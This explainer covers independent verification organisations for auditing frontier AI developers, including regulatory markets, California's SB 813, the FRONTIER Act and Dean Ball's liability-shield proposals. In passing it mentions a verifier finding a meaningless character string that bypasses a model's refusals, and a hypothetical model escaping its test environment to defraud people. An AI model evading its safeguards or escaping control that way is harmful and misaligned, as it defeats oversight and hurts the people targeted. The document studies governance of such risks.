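# Independent Verification Organisations for Auditing Frontier AI Developers

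## What is an independent verification organisation?

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that assesses an AI developer's systems or safety practices under a licence or other formal recognition from government. IVOs are intended mainly for frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models. Supporters present them as a middle course between self-assessment and assessment by a government agency. Legislation on IVOs is recent. California enacted a voluntary scheme in September 2026, which takes effect on 1 January according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to hire an IVO.

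The case for IVOs starts with developers' conflict of interest. A developer knows its own models better than any outsider because it holds the training records, internal test results and incident logs, but it stands to lose money if it reports that a model is not yet safe enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) compares self-assessment to companies "checking their own homework", a practice with a poor record in other industries. The paper argues that publishing more information would only partly help, because many important details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret.

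Governments have the authority to regulate AI but lack the technical knowledge. In *Regulatory Markets*, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark (2023) call this the technical deficit. A legislature can demand that AI be safe or fair, but it struggles to turn that demand into tests that a particular system passes or fails. (Hadfield is a legal scholar. Clark works at Anthropic, so he has a stake in how AI is regulated.) Governments usually leave the detail to industry standards bodies, and Hadfield and Clark think this fails too. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, a company must adopt a responsible-AI policy, set itself objectives such as fairness and document what it does about them, but it still decides what counts as fair and how to measure it. Hadfield and Clark call this the democratic deficit, because private experts make choices about risk that the public never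 gets to vote on.

### The basic arrangement

IVO schemes divide the work among three parties. Government decides what outcome it wants and licenses the verifiers. The verifiers, which may be companies or nonprofits, work out how to test for that outcome and carry out the assessments. Developers submit to assessment because the law requires it or because they get something in return. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for IVO laws, describes the builder, the tester and the standard-setter as "three separate entities" in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*.

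Meridian is an imaginary developer in a country where verification is compulsory. The government requires one outcome, that frontier models not make it easier for terrorists to produce biological weapons. Hadfield and Clark, who work through the same case, would have the government announce a date by which every frontier developer needs a contract with a licensed verifier, and appoint a panel of experts to vet the firms that apply for a licence. The panel assesses whether an applicant's methods would justify high confidence that a model can withstand the most effective known attempts to extract such help. In Meridian's country, the panel licenses three firms.

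In January Meridian compares the three verifiers on price and speed and signs with one. Through the spring the verifier's staff try to talk or trick the model into giving dangerous help. They also read internal records and interview employees, the sort of access Brundage and colleagues recommend, with the most sensitive material open only to a few auditors on the company's premises. They find two faults. A string of apparently meaningless characters gets past the model's refusals, and the executive who decides whether to delay a risky release has a bonus that depends on releasing it.

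In June the verifier sends its report to Meridian and the government at the same time, so Meridian cannot bargain over the findings before officials see them. The FRONTIER Act would require this every six months. Meridian fixes the first fault in a week and argues about the second until August. In September Meridian releases a new model, and the verifier returns early because a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks of a change. A second full report follows in December.

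Meanwhile the government checks the verifier by having its own testers attack models that the verifier has passed. If the attacks succeed, the government can suspend, revoke or attach conditions to the verifier's licence, and Meridian may have to find another verifier. If the scheme had been voluntary, Meridian would have decided in January whether to take part, and passing would have earned it a certificate with some commercial or legal value.

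The arrangement depends heavily on that check of the verifier, which is harder for frontier AI than for most industries. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government could track accident rates for self-driving cars and work out how much each private regulator's clients contribute to them. Counting AI-assisted bioweapon attacks would not be a useful measure, so their example relies on the judgement of an expert panel instead. They accept that governments would need their own technical expertise to tell good verifiers from bad ones. The state would still have to employ specialists, though perhaps fewer than if it did all the testing itself.

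### Evaluations, audits and assessments

*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) groups audits, evaluations and verification together as third-party assessment. People use these terms loosely, but they cover at least three different jobs, and a developer can do well on one while failing another.

A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Meridian's verifier ran one when it attacked the model. The nonprofit METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, run evaluations for dangerous capabilities.

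Compliance audits and adequacy assessments examine the company, and usually its frontier AI framework in particular, the published document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. Suppose Meridian commits in its framework to a two-day bioweapons test before every release. A compliance audit checks whether Meridian ran the full two-day test each time. An adequacy assessment evaluates whether two days of testing would catch a dangerous model, and whether the company's response to a bad result would reduce the risk enough. A company that follows its framework fully will pass the compliance audit, but can still fail the adequacy assessment if the framework is too weak.

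Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares the difference to marking an essay. A quick look shows whether the student answered the question, but judging whether the argument is sound takes much more work. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) reserves the word "assessment" for the harder task, and its test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is a broad judgement to give a private firm, and it looks much like the value-laden choices that Hadfield and Clark wanted governments to keep for themselves.

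Specialists disagree about whether one organisation should do all of this. In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck separates generating facts, as a model evaluation does, from analysing evidence, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Buck thinks these tasks require such different skills that combining them gains little, and criticises *Frontier AI Auditing* for doing so. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, combines them on purpose. They argue that risk comes from the model together with the computers it runs on and the people who decide how to use it, and that a model can do harm inside the company without reaching a customer, so someone has to assess all of these together. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since Brundage and colleagues would let an auditor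 subcontract the parts it cannot do well.

### Licences and lawsuits

A licence is a permission that a body must hold before it may do a job, and that government can take away. Designation is official recognition that a body is fit for the job. Under California's *SB 813*, written by Senator McNerney, an IVO is an AI auditor that a state agency has designated as having demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks.

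Many schemes offer protection from lawsuits as their main reward, so the remaining terms concern lawsuits. Tort liability is the duty to compensate people one has wrongfully harmed, which victims enforce by suing. In negligence cases, the most common kind, the victim has to show that the company did not take reasonable care. A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from certain lawsuits if it meets stated conditions. A rebuttable presumption gives weaker protection, because the court assumes that the company took reasonable care but the victim can still win by proving that it did not.

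The legal effect of certification changed between early drafts of SB 813. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for an April hearing, describes a version in which certification would have given a developer civil immunity for harms that its AI caused. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), from two weeks later, describes a version that replaced immunity with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care.

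### From regulatory markets to IVOs

The idea is older than the current bills. Hadfield set out a general version in her 2017 book *Rules for a Flat World*. She and Clark, who then worked at OpenAI, applied it to AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), a preprint first released in December 2019. They distinguish a regulatory market from self-regulation on the grounds that the government, rather than the regulated companies, decides what regulation must achieve.

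In the fuller account of 2023, government sets objectives and licenses several private regulators. Every company in the field must buy the services of one, but can switch between them. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on how much safety they deliver, since each must show that it achieves the government's outcome to get and keep its licence. They can use different methods to achieve it. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven regulators of facial recognition, all trying to ensure that the software works equally well for different groups of people. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one convenes jury-like panels of ordinary people to look at test cases. Each country licenses whichever regulators it trusts. Hadfield and Clark mainly hope that competition will draw investment into better tools for overseeing AI, which they doubt a public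 agency would ever build.

Their private regulators would have more power than most currently proposed IVOs. They could set binding requirements for their clients and, with the government's authorisation, collect fines. An IVO in the American bills mainly examines, certifies and reports, leaving punishment to officials and courts.

Fathom took the idea from journals to legislatures. It describes itself as a nonprofit funded by philanthropy that takes no donations from corporations, including frontier developers. *How Fathom's Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations*, by Andrew Freedman, describes how the group arrived at the idea. Fathom's staff had studied earlier private rule-making, such as the time zones that American railway companies agreed on in 1883, 35 years before Congress made them law. They had also commissioned polls, in which 65% of voters said they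 would trust a public-private coalition to develop guardrails for AI, compared with 50% for the companies alone and 45% for the federal government. The coalition in the question included AI companies, so the result is weak support for verifiers that are independent of them. Fathom then combined regulatory markets with tort law, because every state already has tort law, a standard of care that one state defines tends to influence the others, and physical injury and property damage were among the near-term harms that most worried people.

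Fathom originally proposed "multistakeholder regulatory organisations" (MROs), which a state attorney general would license. Developers could volunteer for certification, and a certified developer would have a defence against claims for injury or property damage unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The MRO could withdraw the certificate, and the attorney general could withdraw the MRO's licence. Dean Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, proposed a similar scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), but limited the protection to harm from customers' misuse of a model.

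SB 813 began in 2025 as a bill about MROs. By January 2026, with Fathom as its sponsor, the bill used the term "independent verification organization" instead. In the definition given in the California Legislature's analysis of that version, a "multistakeholder partnership" was only one of several forms an IVO could take. The new name suits the narrower role Fathom now proposes. Fathom first described MROs as bodies that set standards, but it now wants government to set the outcomes and IVOs to test for them. The January version did not fully reflect this change, since IVOs would still certify products against requirements they prescribed themselves.

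Verifiers do not yet exist on the scale these plans assume. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* describes a February 2026 workshop where panellists reported that developers' demand for independent assessment was still weak and that investors were hesitant to fund its growth.

### Four choices

Schemes called IVOs can differ widely, mostly on four points. One is whether assessment is voluntary or compulsory. Hadfield and Clark would require every company in a regulated field to take part, while Ball's proposal and Fathom's early one would leave participation voluntary. Fathom now favours compulsory verification for catastrophic dangers, such as biological weapons or loss of control over an AI system, and voluntary verification for ordinary harm to people and property. It concedes that a competitive market of verifiers fits voluntary verification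 more naturally, which is a difficulty for proposals like Hadfield and Clark's that rely on competition in a compulsory system.

In most schemes, the developer chooses and pays its verifier. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that this rewards leniency. He points to the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, competed for business from the banks whose securities they rated. Clark and Hadfield's preprint had already treated those agencies as a warning. Alternatives include pooled funding and making insurers do the verifying.

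Proposals differ just as much on whether the verifier should judge the developer's compliance with its own framework, the adequacy of that framework, or the model itself. The FRONTIER Act would subject large developers to a compliance audit and the very largest to an adequacy assessment as well. Fathom says an IVO must also test models with its own tools, and likens this to crash-testing a car instead of reading the manufacturer's paperwork.

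Finally, schemes differ in what a developer gains by passing. Under a compulsory scheme, it may gain only the right to stay in business. A voluntary scheme has to offer more, such as a mark that customers trust, easier access to insurance, evidence to show a court, a rebuttable presumption or a full safe harbour. Stronger legal protection will make joining more attractive to developers, but it also means an injured person loses more if the verifier was wrong.

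## How would Dean Ball's private governance scheme work?

In the scheme Ball set out in April 2025, a frontier developer volunteers for oversight by a licensed private body. In return, people harmed by the developer's users cannot sue the developer, with some exceptions.

Ball prefers private bodies mainly because so little is known about how to govern AI. In *On Private Governance*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argued that nobody yet knows how to measure how safe or reliable an AI system is, and that governments should generally avoid making rules to pursue goals they cannot define. Private bodies could try different rules and drop the ones that fail. He would not give a government the same freedom to change rules quickly, because governments can imprison people. He admitted that his approach means trusting the AI field, including companies, to help govern itself, and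 called that a risk worth taking.

### From licence to certificate

A legislature would first create a commission to license private bodies. In the federal version, some seats would go automatically to officials from agencies with AI expertise, such as the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy or of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress and the president would appoint the other members, ideally researchers from outside government. A state could set up a similar commission with its attorney general and the heads of its public research universities. Ball prefers the federal version, which would give the whole country one liability rule and draw on more expertise.

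The commission could approve or reject applicants, investigate the bodies it had licensed and the developers they certified, and revoke licences. It would also audit each body periodically before renewing its licence. It would not have broad rule-making authority, because Ball fears that its mission would expand and politicians would interfere. For the same reason, he would have the statute limit the commission to the harms tort law covers, chiefly physical injury and lost or damaged property. Legislators who wanted the scheme to cover algorithmic bias as well would have to offer developers protection from civil rights suits in exchange.

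Ball wants licences to go only to bodies that have demonstrated their independence from industry, but he also wants the commission to review applications with a narrow focus on technical capability. These requirements are hard to reconcile. He suggests protecting independence through rules such as making staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the boards, and limiting the proportion of staff who recently worked there. To enforce such rules, the commission would have to examine much more than technical capability.

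A developer can choose a licensed body and apply to it for a certificate. Each body publishes its own technical standards for safety and security, checks that the developer meets them, and repeats the audit every year. The certificate goes to the company rather than to a particular model. Ball argues that developers update their models almost weekly, so a rule written around one model soon goes out of date. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan make the same case for laws that cover large developers instead of models or uses.

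Ball leaves the content of the standards almost entirely to the bodies. He lists practices that good governance should encourage, including checking training data for security flaws, making models resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and monitoring use for illicit requests, but he makes none of them a condition of a licence. He hopes the bodies will specialise. One might serve startups that build agents on other companies' models, and another developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. He also expects the bodies to use AI, for instance to write model evaluations, and thinks this could allow kinds of oversight that nobody can design in advance.

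Much as in Fathom's early plan, a developer loses its legal protection if the body that certified it withdraws the certificate, if the commission revokes that body's licence, or if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Gross negligence is an extreme failure of care, so a certified developer that makes an ordinary careless mistake keeps its protection. Ball does not say who decides whether a mistake was ordinary or grossly negligent. If courts decide, victims will allege gross negligence, and judges and juries will still hear some of the technical disputes he wants to take away from them.

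Developers can also leave the scheme. Shortly before the paper, Ball published a version of it in *putting private governance into action*, also on Hyperdimensional. He wrote that a developer could withdraw at any time and lose only its shield, which makes the proposal "all upside" for developers.

### What the shield covers

If a criminal uses a certified developer's model to break into a hospital's computers, Ball's scheme prevents the hospital from suing the developer in tort. The hospital can still sue the criminal, who may be hard to find or unable to pay. This protection does not apply if the model escapes from the developer's own test environment and defrauds strangers, because the developer itself was using the model. It also does not cover ordinary corporate liability, such as a claim by someone who slips and falls at the company's offices, or claims under civil rights, consumer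 protection or environmental statutes.

Many harms from AI agents would fall between those cases. A customer might give an agent an innocent task, which the agent carries out in a way that injures someone else. Nobody has misused the model, so the developer would seem to have no shield under the paper's wording, but it would have a strong incentive to argue that the customer had misused the agent. A commenter on Hyperdimensional asked what would happen if a certified startup's agent, meant to give elderly people financial advice, scammed them out of millions of dollars. Ball replied that it would depend partly on whether the startup had deployed the agent itself or sold it to another company that did. He added that such a bad failure would probably indicate malfeasance by the developer.

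The newsletter version would have shielded certified developers from all tort liability in the state. The paper narrows the shield to misuse by others, and Ball suggests further ways to limit it, including by the size of the harm. A developer would have full safe harbour for incidents below a certain amount of property damage (he suggests $500 million) or a certain number of deaths. Above the threshold, the law could give it only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, or no protection at all. If fraudsters used a certified model to steal $2 billion, the victims could then sue the developer, but under the presumption they would have to prove that the developer had been careless. Courts normally work out the size of a loss during the lawsuit, but here someone would have to estimate it beforehand to establish whether the victims may sue. Ball would have the statute name a neutral party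 to do this.

The other softer version replaces the safe harbour with a rebuttable presumption against all tort claims, including those unrelated to misuse. This covers more claims but protects developers less strongly, and Ball expects that some might decline to join. Of the two changes, the size limit seems more important for safety. Without it, the safe harbour covers a catastrophe on the same terms as a minor fraud, which is odd in a scheme that Ball intends mainly for the most serious harms.

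### The case against lawsuits

Ball argues that American tort law, which probably applies to AI developers already, would handle misuse badly. His main argument is about platform technologies, which most other activities depend on. A power company can be liable if it neglects a transmission line and starts a fire, but nobody can sensibly sue it because a criminal used electricity. Similarly, fraud victims cannot sue the phone company. Ball says American law protects these industries because people can misuse their services in too many ways for lawsuits to manage. He adds that many of these industries are heavily regulated by other means.

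Ball thinks AI will be a platform in the same sense, with an even wider range of misuses. Negligence depends on whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable, and it is hard to think of any human wrongdoing that the developer of a human-level AI could not foresee. He imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives the drinker human intelligence. He asks whether the finder, after selling the water, should be liable for everything that anyone does with human intelligence from then on.

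The comparison with electricity has limits, because developers can do much more about misuse than a power company can. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they can monitor customers' use of models, at least those that run on the developers' own computers. Ball accepts much of this earlier in the paper. He describes AI agents that commit 10,000 frauds in a day, says that action by the developer would often work better than policing each fraud, and concludes that any sound scheme must make developers bear some of the cost of such harm. He relies on certification to replace the pressure of lawsuits, which it can do only if the standards are demanding.

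Ball also has practical complaints about the courts. Most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement and set no precedent, and juries have awarded very different sums for similar harms. Plaintiffs have an incentive to sue whichever company has the most money. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a company deployed Manus and it caused harm, Anthropic would be by far the easiest target in an American court, whatever its share of the blame. Developers of open-weight models would be especially exposed to lawsuits, since they could always have been safer by keeping their models closed. And if courts wrote the first AI safety standards, one bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their competition with China.

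Ball says that uncertainty about liability in the 1980s left makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment unable to afford insurance, and sometimes unable to get it at all. He adds on Hyperdimensional that lawsuits can discourage honesty. A developer that discovers an unlikely but serious danger that would be expensive to fix has a reason to keep quiet, so that it can later argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

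Ball's argument is weakest on compensation. He points out that victims receive only about half of the money awarded in tort cases, compared with about 85% under the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, a federal alternative to suing vaccine makers. But his own scheme has no compensation fund, and if a user harms someone with a certified model, the victim would receive nothing from the developer.

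Several readers of Hyperdimensional thought the shield went too far. One argued that no set of rules could cover every risk, and that the threat of liability makes companies look for dangers the rules have missed. Ball doubted that this works for catastrophes, because a catastrophe would bankrupt most developers and companies tend to ignore risks so large that planning for them seems pointless. Another reader objected that nobody could yet assess AI safety well enough to certify it. Ball agreed, but said this was less true than a year earlier and expected the methods to mature further before any scheme could start.

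Ball also observed that insurers avoid AI because nobody can model the risks, and the reader replied that certifiers would have the same problem. This objection is serious because much of the harm from a certifier's mistake would fall on people who have lost their right to sue, whereas an insurer that misjudges a developer pays for the mistake itself.

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, is sympathetic to private governance, but in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* he objects to how Ball would get developers to join. Leicht argues that developers will accept oversight only while they fear the alternative, so legislators who wanted the scheme to work would have to leave tort law as bad as Ball says it is. New companies, and companies working on other new technologies, would remain subject to it. Ball had said in a comment that he "rejects the casino" of random liability,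 and Leicht answers that the scheme depends on keeping that liability in place. Ball's paper contains a partial reply, that developers who find ordinary tort law less burdensome can stay under it. Their decisions would show which system developers prefer, but the people they might harm do not get to choose.

### When a licensed body is too lenient

Developers in Ball's scheme choose which body certifies them, so they might all choose the most lenient one. His safeguard is that if the commission revokes a body's licence for negligence, every developer the body certified loses its liability shield, including those that did nothing wrong.

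In Ball's example, Companies A and B both seek certificates from Private Regulator C, known to be the most lenient on the market. C oversees B badly, and B's models cause a major harm. The commission revokes C's licence, so A loses its liability protection along with B. If A had anticipated this, it would have chosen a stricter regulator.

Whether A does so will depend on how the costs compare. Let S be the amount that A saves in a year by using C instead of a strict body, mostly on safety work that it can skip. Let p be the chance that the commission revokes C's licence during the year, and V the value to A of the protection it would then lose. If strict bodies almost never lose their licences, C is the better bargain only when

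S > p × V

Ball gives no figures, so the ones in this example are invented. Using C saves A $5 million a year. The shield is worth $200 million a year, and A would need a year to get a new one, so losing it would cost A $200 million. There is a 20% chance that one of C's clients causes a serious harm, a 50% chance that investigators then find C negligent, and a 50% chance that the commission responds by revoking C's licence. Multiplying these gives a p of 5%, so A's expected loss is $10 million. That is more than the $5 million it saves, so A should choose the strict body.

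The answer changes if the commission is reluctant to revoke licences, and Ball has conceded that it would be. On Hyperdimensional he called revocation "a really expensive thing for a state to do", and said that the harm would have to be quite bad to prompt it. He saw this as an advantage, because it would make private bodies care most about major harms. But if the commission revoked a negligent body's licence only one time in ten, p would fall to 1% and A's expected loss to $2 million, and A would do better with C. A sloppy body that had been lucky enough to avoid a disaster would have little to fear, because Ball's commission has no lesser penalty, such as a fine or a suspension.

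Revocation also gets harder as a body gains clients. If C certified every large American developer, revoking its licence would expose the whole frontier industry to lawsuits, so a commission might decide against it. The safeguard would then be weakest when developers had moved to the lenient body, which is what it is supposed to prevent. The threat of revocation could also discourage developers from reporting each other. If A reported that C was overlooking B's failings, C might lose its licence and A its own protection from lawsuits.

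Another problem is that Ball would let innocent developers move to a new private body when theirs loses its licence. In the version of the example on Hyperdimensional, a developer called Ganthropic leaves its model open to a well-known attack because the fix would use too much computing power. Its private body has quietly agreed to allow this, and an attacker steals the data of hundreds of millions of users. The body loses its licence. Ganthropic struggles to find a replacement, but BlopenAI, another client that did nothing wrong, can move to a new body. This is fairer to BlopenAI, but it weakens the deterrent. If Company A could get a new certificate in three months, it would lose only a quarter of a year's protection, worth $50 million in the example above. Even with p at 5%, its expected loss would be $2.5 million, and the lenient body would again be the better bargain.

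The shield may also be worth very little to some developers. Leicht argues that a company that believes it is about to release world-changing technology might not worry about later lawsuits, and could leave the scheme just when oversight mattered most. Leicht accepts that such cases are unlikely, but thinks they include many of the ways AI could go badly wrong. Ball himself believes that companies ignore ruinous risks, and a developer that ignores the risk of a catastrophic lawsuit will not give up much for protection against one. Leicht concludes that government would still need the ability to intervene before a release, and worries that government would let that ability decay if private bodies seemed to be coping.

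Some of these weaknesses have possible remedies. Ball has suggested making developers retroactively liable for harms egregious enough to make them lose their certificates. He presents this as optional, which implies that in the basic scheme revocation would remove the shield only for later harms, and victims of the original disaster would still have to show recklessness, deceit or gross negligence. Legislators could also make each body post a large bond and forfeit it if it lost its licence. The threat of losing money already paid in may be a stronger deterrent than the threat of losing future business, and the bond could help compensate victims. Penalties short of revoking a licence would probably help most, because a commission will be more willing to punish a negligent body if it can avoid punishing that body's innocent clients.

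### Who funds the bodies

Ball's paper does not say who would pay the private bodies. He discusses their funding only when arguing against giving the job to a government agency. He says Congress might underfund an agency, whereas philanthropists have "ample interest" in AI governance and private bodies "could be amply funded with private dollars". He does not set a fee or forbid developers to pay the bodies that certify them. He expects the bodies to compete on cost, which suggests that developers would pay them, as Weil also assumes.

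Ball had specified on Hyperdimensional that the bodies would be non-profits, but the paper calls them only private. He does not explain in either place who would fund the commission. It would presumably depend on a legislature for its budget, so it would face the same risk of underfunding that he sees for an agency.

Ball returned to the cost of verification in early 2026 in another Hyperdimensional essay, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. He estimated that financial auditors charge a public company less than 0.10% of its revenue on average, a figure he got from OpenAI's Codex, an AI agent, and checked roughly against Google searches. At that rate, a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would pay less than $20 million a year. In the same essay he criticised early drafts of California's and New York's AI transparency laws for requiring audits without settling key questions,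 including the auditors' financial independence, which his own proposals also leave unsettled.

### How the design changed in 2026

After the 2025 paper, Ball worked in the White House, where he contributed to the administration's AI Action Plan. He published his most recent design in June 2026, in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. It differs from the two earlier versions on most of the main points.

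| | Newsletter version, 2025 | Paper, April 2025 | *What Should Be Done*, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who licenses the bodies | A state attorney general or commission | A commission, preferably federal | A federal agency or a council of appointed officials |
| What the bodies check | The developer against the body's own standards | The same | The developer against its own framework, and how it governs the use of AI to build better AI |
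| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory, or voluntary with rewards |
| What certification brings | A shield from all tort claims in the state | A shield from tort claims over misuse | Permission to operate, or a reward such as a safe harbour or access to government contracts |

Compulsory certification would answer two of Leicht's objections. Developers could no longer leave the scheme just before an important release, and legislators would not have to keep tort liability threatening enough to make them join. Ball thinks a voluntary scheme could also strongly pressure developers to join without a liability shield, because large companies would avoid buying from an uncertified developer and insurers would hesitate to cover it. He says that a draft bill in Congress, which Weil identifies as the predecessor of the FRONTIER Act, comes very close to what he wants. He still praised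 the states as laboratories for policy in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a podcast interview from the same month.

The June design does not include collective revocation, but may need it less. Ball imagines separate bodies for cyber risks, biological risks, and the internal governance of AI research done by AI. If each risk had only one body, a developer could not switch to a more lenient one. But the bodies would also face little competition, and in 2025 Ball had counted on competition to keep costs down and encourage new methods.

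Leicht had also warned that governments might treat advanced models as security assets and remove them from private oversight, or require such expensive security from the private bodies that few could enter the market. Government policy later moved some way in that direction. In June Ball complained that the administration had restricted the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI on security grounds, which he called a de facto licensing regime with no published requirements. His proposal would let national-security agencies keep testing models for the threats they understand best, such as foreign hackers, while private bodies did the regulatory work.

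The positions of Ball and other specialists in auditing have moved closer together. In *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal*, Miles Brundage said that the 2025 scheme had many appealing properties. He published his comments with some of Ball's replies, but the two reached no conclusion, and Brundage was not sure he endorsed everything he had said. By January 2026, Ball had co-authored a paper with Brundage and others that called for audits of whole companies.

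Ball worked on these ideas at Fathom for most of a year, and his interests have changed since his 2025 paper. By early 2026 he was also an unpaid adviser to the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute and held a small stake in the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance startup that might benefit if insurers began to require verification. In June the Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) announced that he would start at OpenAI on 6 July. According to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), his job would include shaping the company's frontier AI policy and its internal governance, which is one of the things he wants private bodies to audit. Ball disclosed the appointment in the June essay and said that the proposal was his own.

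In Ball's 2025 scheme, the bodies would have held developers to standards that the bodies had written. In the 2026 version they would start with compliance audits, which is the change that would suit developers best. Ball gave an example on Hyperdimensional of why these audits are needed. Within a day of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, a campaign group called The Midas Project alleged that the company had broken California's transparency law by departing from its published safety policy. The policy was ambiguous, and no trusted institution existed to resolve the ambiguities, so people argued about it online.

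Ball concedes that critics can legitimately object to a scheme that only checks developers against their own frameworks. He replies in *What Should Be Done* that nobody yet knows what an excellent safety standard would contain, that the leading developers are best placed to write good ones, and that time is short. These are reasonable grounds for starting with compliance audits, but much weaker grounds for rewarding audited developers with a safe harbour, which Ball still lists as an option, because each developer would then be writing the conditions for its own legal protection.

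Ball hopes that auditors who work closely with developers for a few years will learn enough to agree on best practice. Somebody could then write safety standards for the whole industry. In the 2025 paper, Ball gave that job to the private bodies, but he now says he is neutral on whether they or a government agency should do it.

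## Why not let a government agency do the assessing?

Ball was less neutral in 2025, when he argued at length against putting a central government regulator in charge of AI safety. He predicted that every profession threatened by AI would lobby the regulator, Congress would underfund it, developers would be afraid to share secrets with it, and it would be slow to adopt technology. He had in mind an agency with broad powers to make rules. Agency-led assessment, in which a government body's own staff test models or audit developers, is a narrower job. Public bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union now do some of this work or have the power to do it, which gives a record to compare with his predictions.

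### One place to lobby

Ball starts from public choice economics, which explains regulators' behaviour by the incentives of the officials, lobbyists and politicians involved. One danger it predicts is regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to favour those it regulates or other organised groups. Capture can happen without corruption, because in a highly technical field the companies know much more than the officials, who find it hard not to defer to them.

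Ball worries more about the industries that AI threatens than about the technology companies, which he says have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. The threatened industries include schools and universities, hospitals, banks, law firms and the media, and some of them are among the most powerful interest groups in American politics. A single regulator for frontier AI would give them all one place to ask for protection. They might ask, for example, for a rule that a licensed professional must review any AI output that competes with the profession's work. Ball thinks elected politicians should settle such conflicts in the open, and that a central regulator would tempt them to hand the problem to supposedly neutral technicians.

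Ball took his example of compulsory professional review from a Nevada Senate bill, so such rules can start in a legislature even where there is no AI regulator to lobby. He concedes that almost any regulation of almost any technology carries these risks, but claims they are worst when one agency regulates a technology with so many uses.

That claim applies only weakly to an agency that assesses nothing but catastrophic risk. Lawyers who wanted to stop Meridian's model from drafting wills would gain nothing by lobbying an agency that tests whether the model helps people make biological weapons. They would first have to persuade Congress to widen the agency's scope. Congress could make that harder by fixing the scope in the statute, as Ball would do for his licensing commission.

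Ball also objects that governments normally have a monopoly on regulation, although Americans distrust most other monopolies. Assessment has been less of a monopoly than he feared. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations tested the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

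### Technology and staff

Ball argues that a body that governs AI will need to use AI, and that government agencies are slow to adopt new technology for cultural, bureaucratic and legal reasons. He concedes that they might catch up with the last decade's technology, such as cloud computing, but thinks they are unlikely to lead in using the next decade's.

The UK AI Security Institute is the best evidence that a public body can do technical work at the frontier. In December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. The test required a network difficult enough to challenge the newest models, and staff who could run those models as agents inside it. But this was a model evaluation in one field, cyber security, and is little evidence of whether the institute could audit a whole company.

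American agencies have come closer to what Ball predicted. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos weeks after its release. Mythos was then among the AI models best able to carry out cyberattacks.

Ball did not think hiring was a special weakness of government. He wrote in a footnote that fixed pay scales and slow recruitment might make it harder for agencies to find experts, but that the British and American AI institutes had by most accounts hired well. People had accepted the obstacles for the sake of public service. A few months after his paper, the American institute became CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing and standards office.

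CAISI's leadership was unstable in 2026. In April the AI researcher Collin Burns lost the job of director after four days. In an August letter to the Commerce Secretary, the congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote that many people blamed this on the administration's hostility towards Burns's former employer. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the Commerce Department confirmed his departure in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The head of CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), then became acting director.

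By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still had no permanent leader, and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Two former officials said anonymously that the administration had asked CAISI to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might soften or suppress its findings to please the industry, while others thought closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and money.

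Ball's concession about hiring still holds up reasonably well, since Burns was willing to take the job. CAISI's trouble in 2026 was political interference and unstable leadership, whereas Ball's argument about lobbying is mainly about pressure from interest groups. Making CAISI an independent agency might not help. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, points out that the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. Thomas therefore wants an industry-run body under government supervision, with a board that the president cannot dismiss. IVO schemes would have the same weakness, though, because the president can also dismiss the officials who license private assessors.

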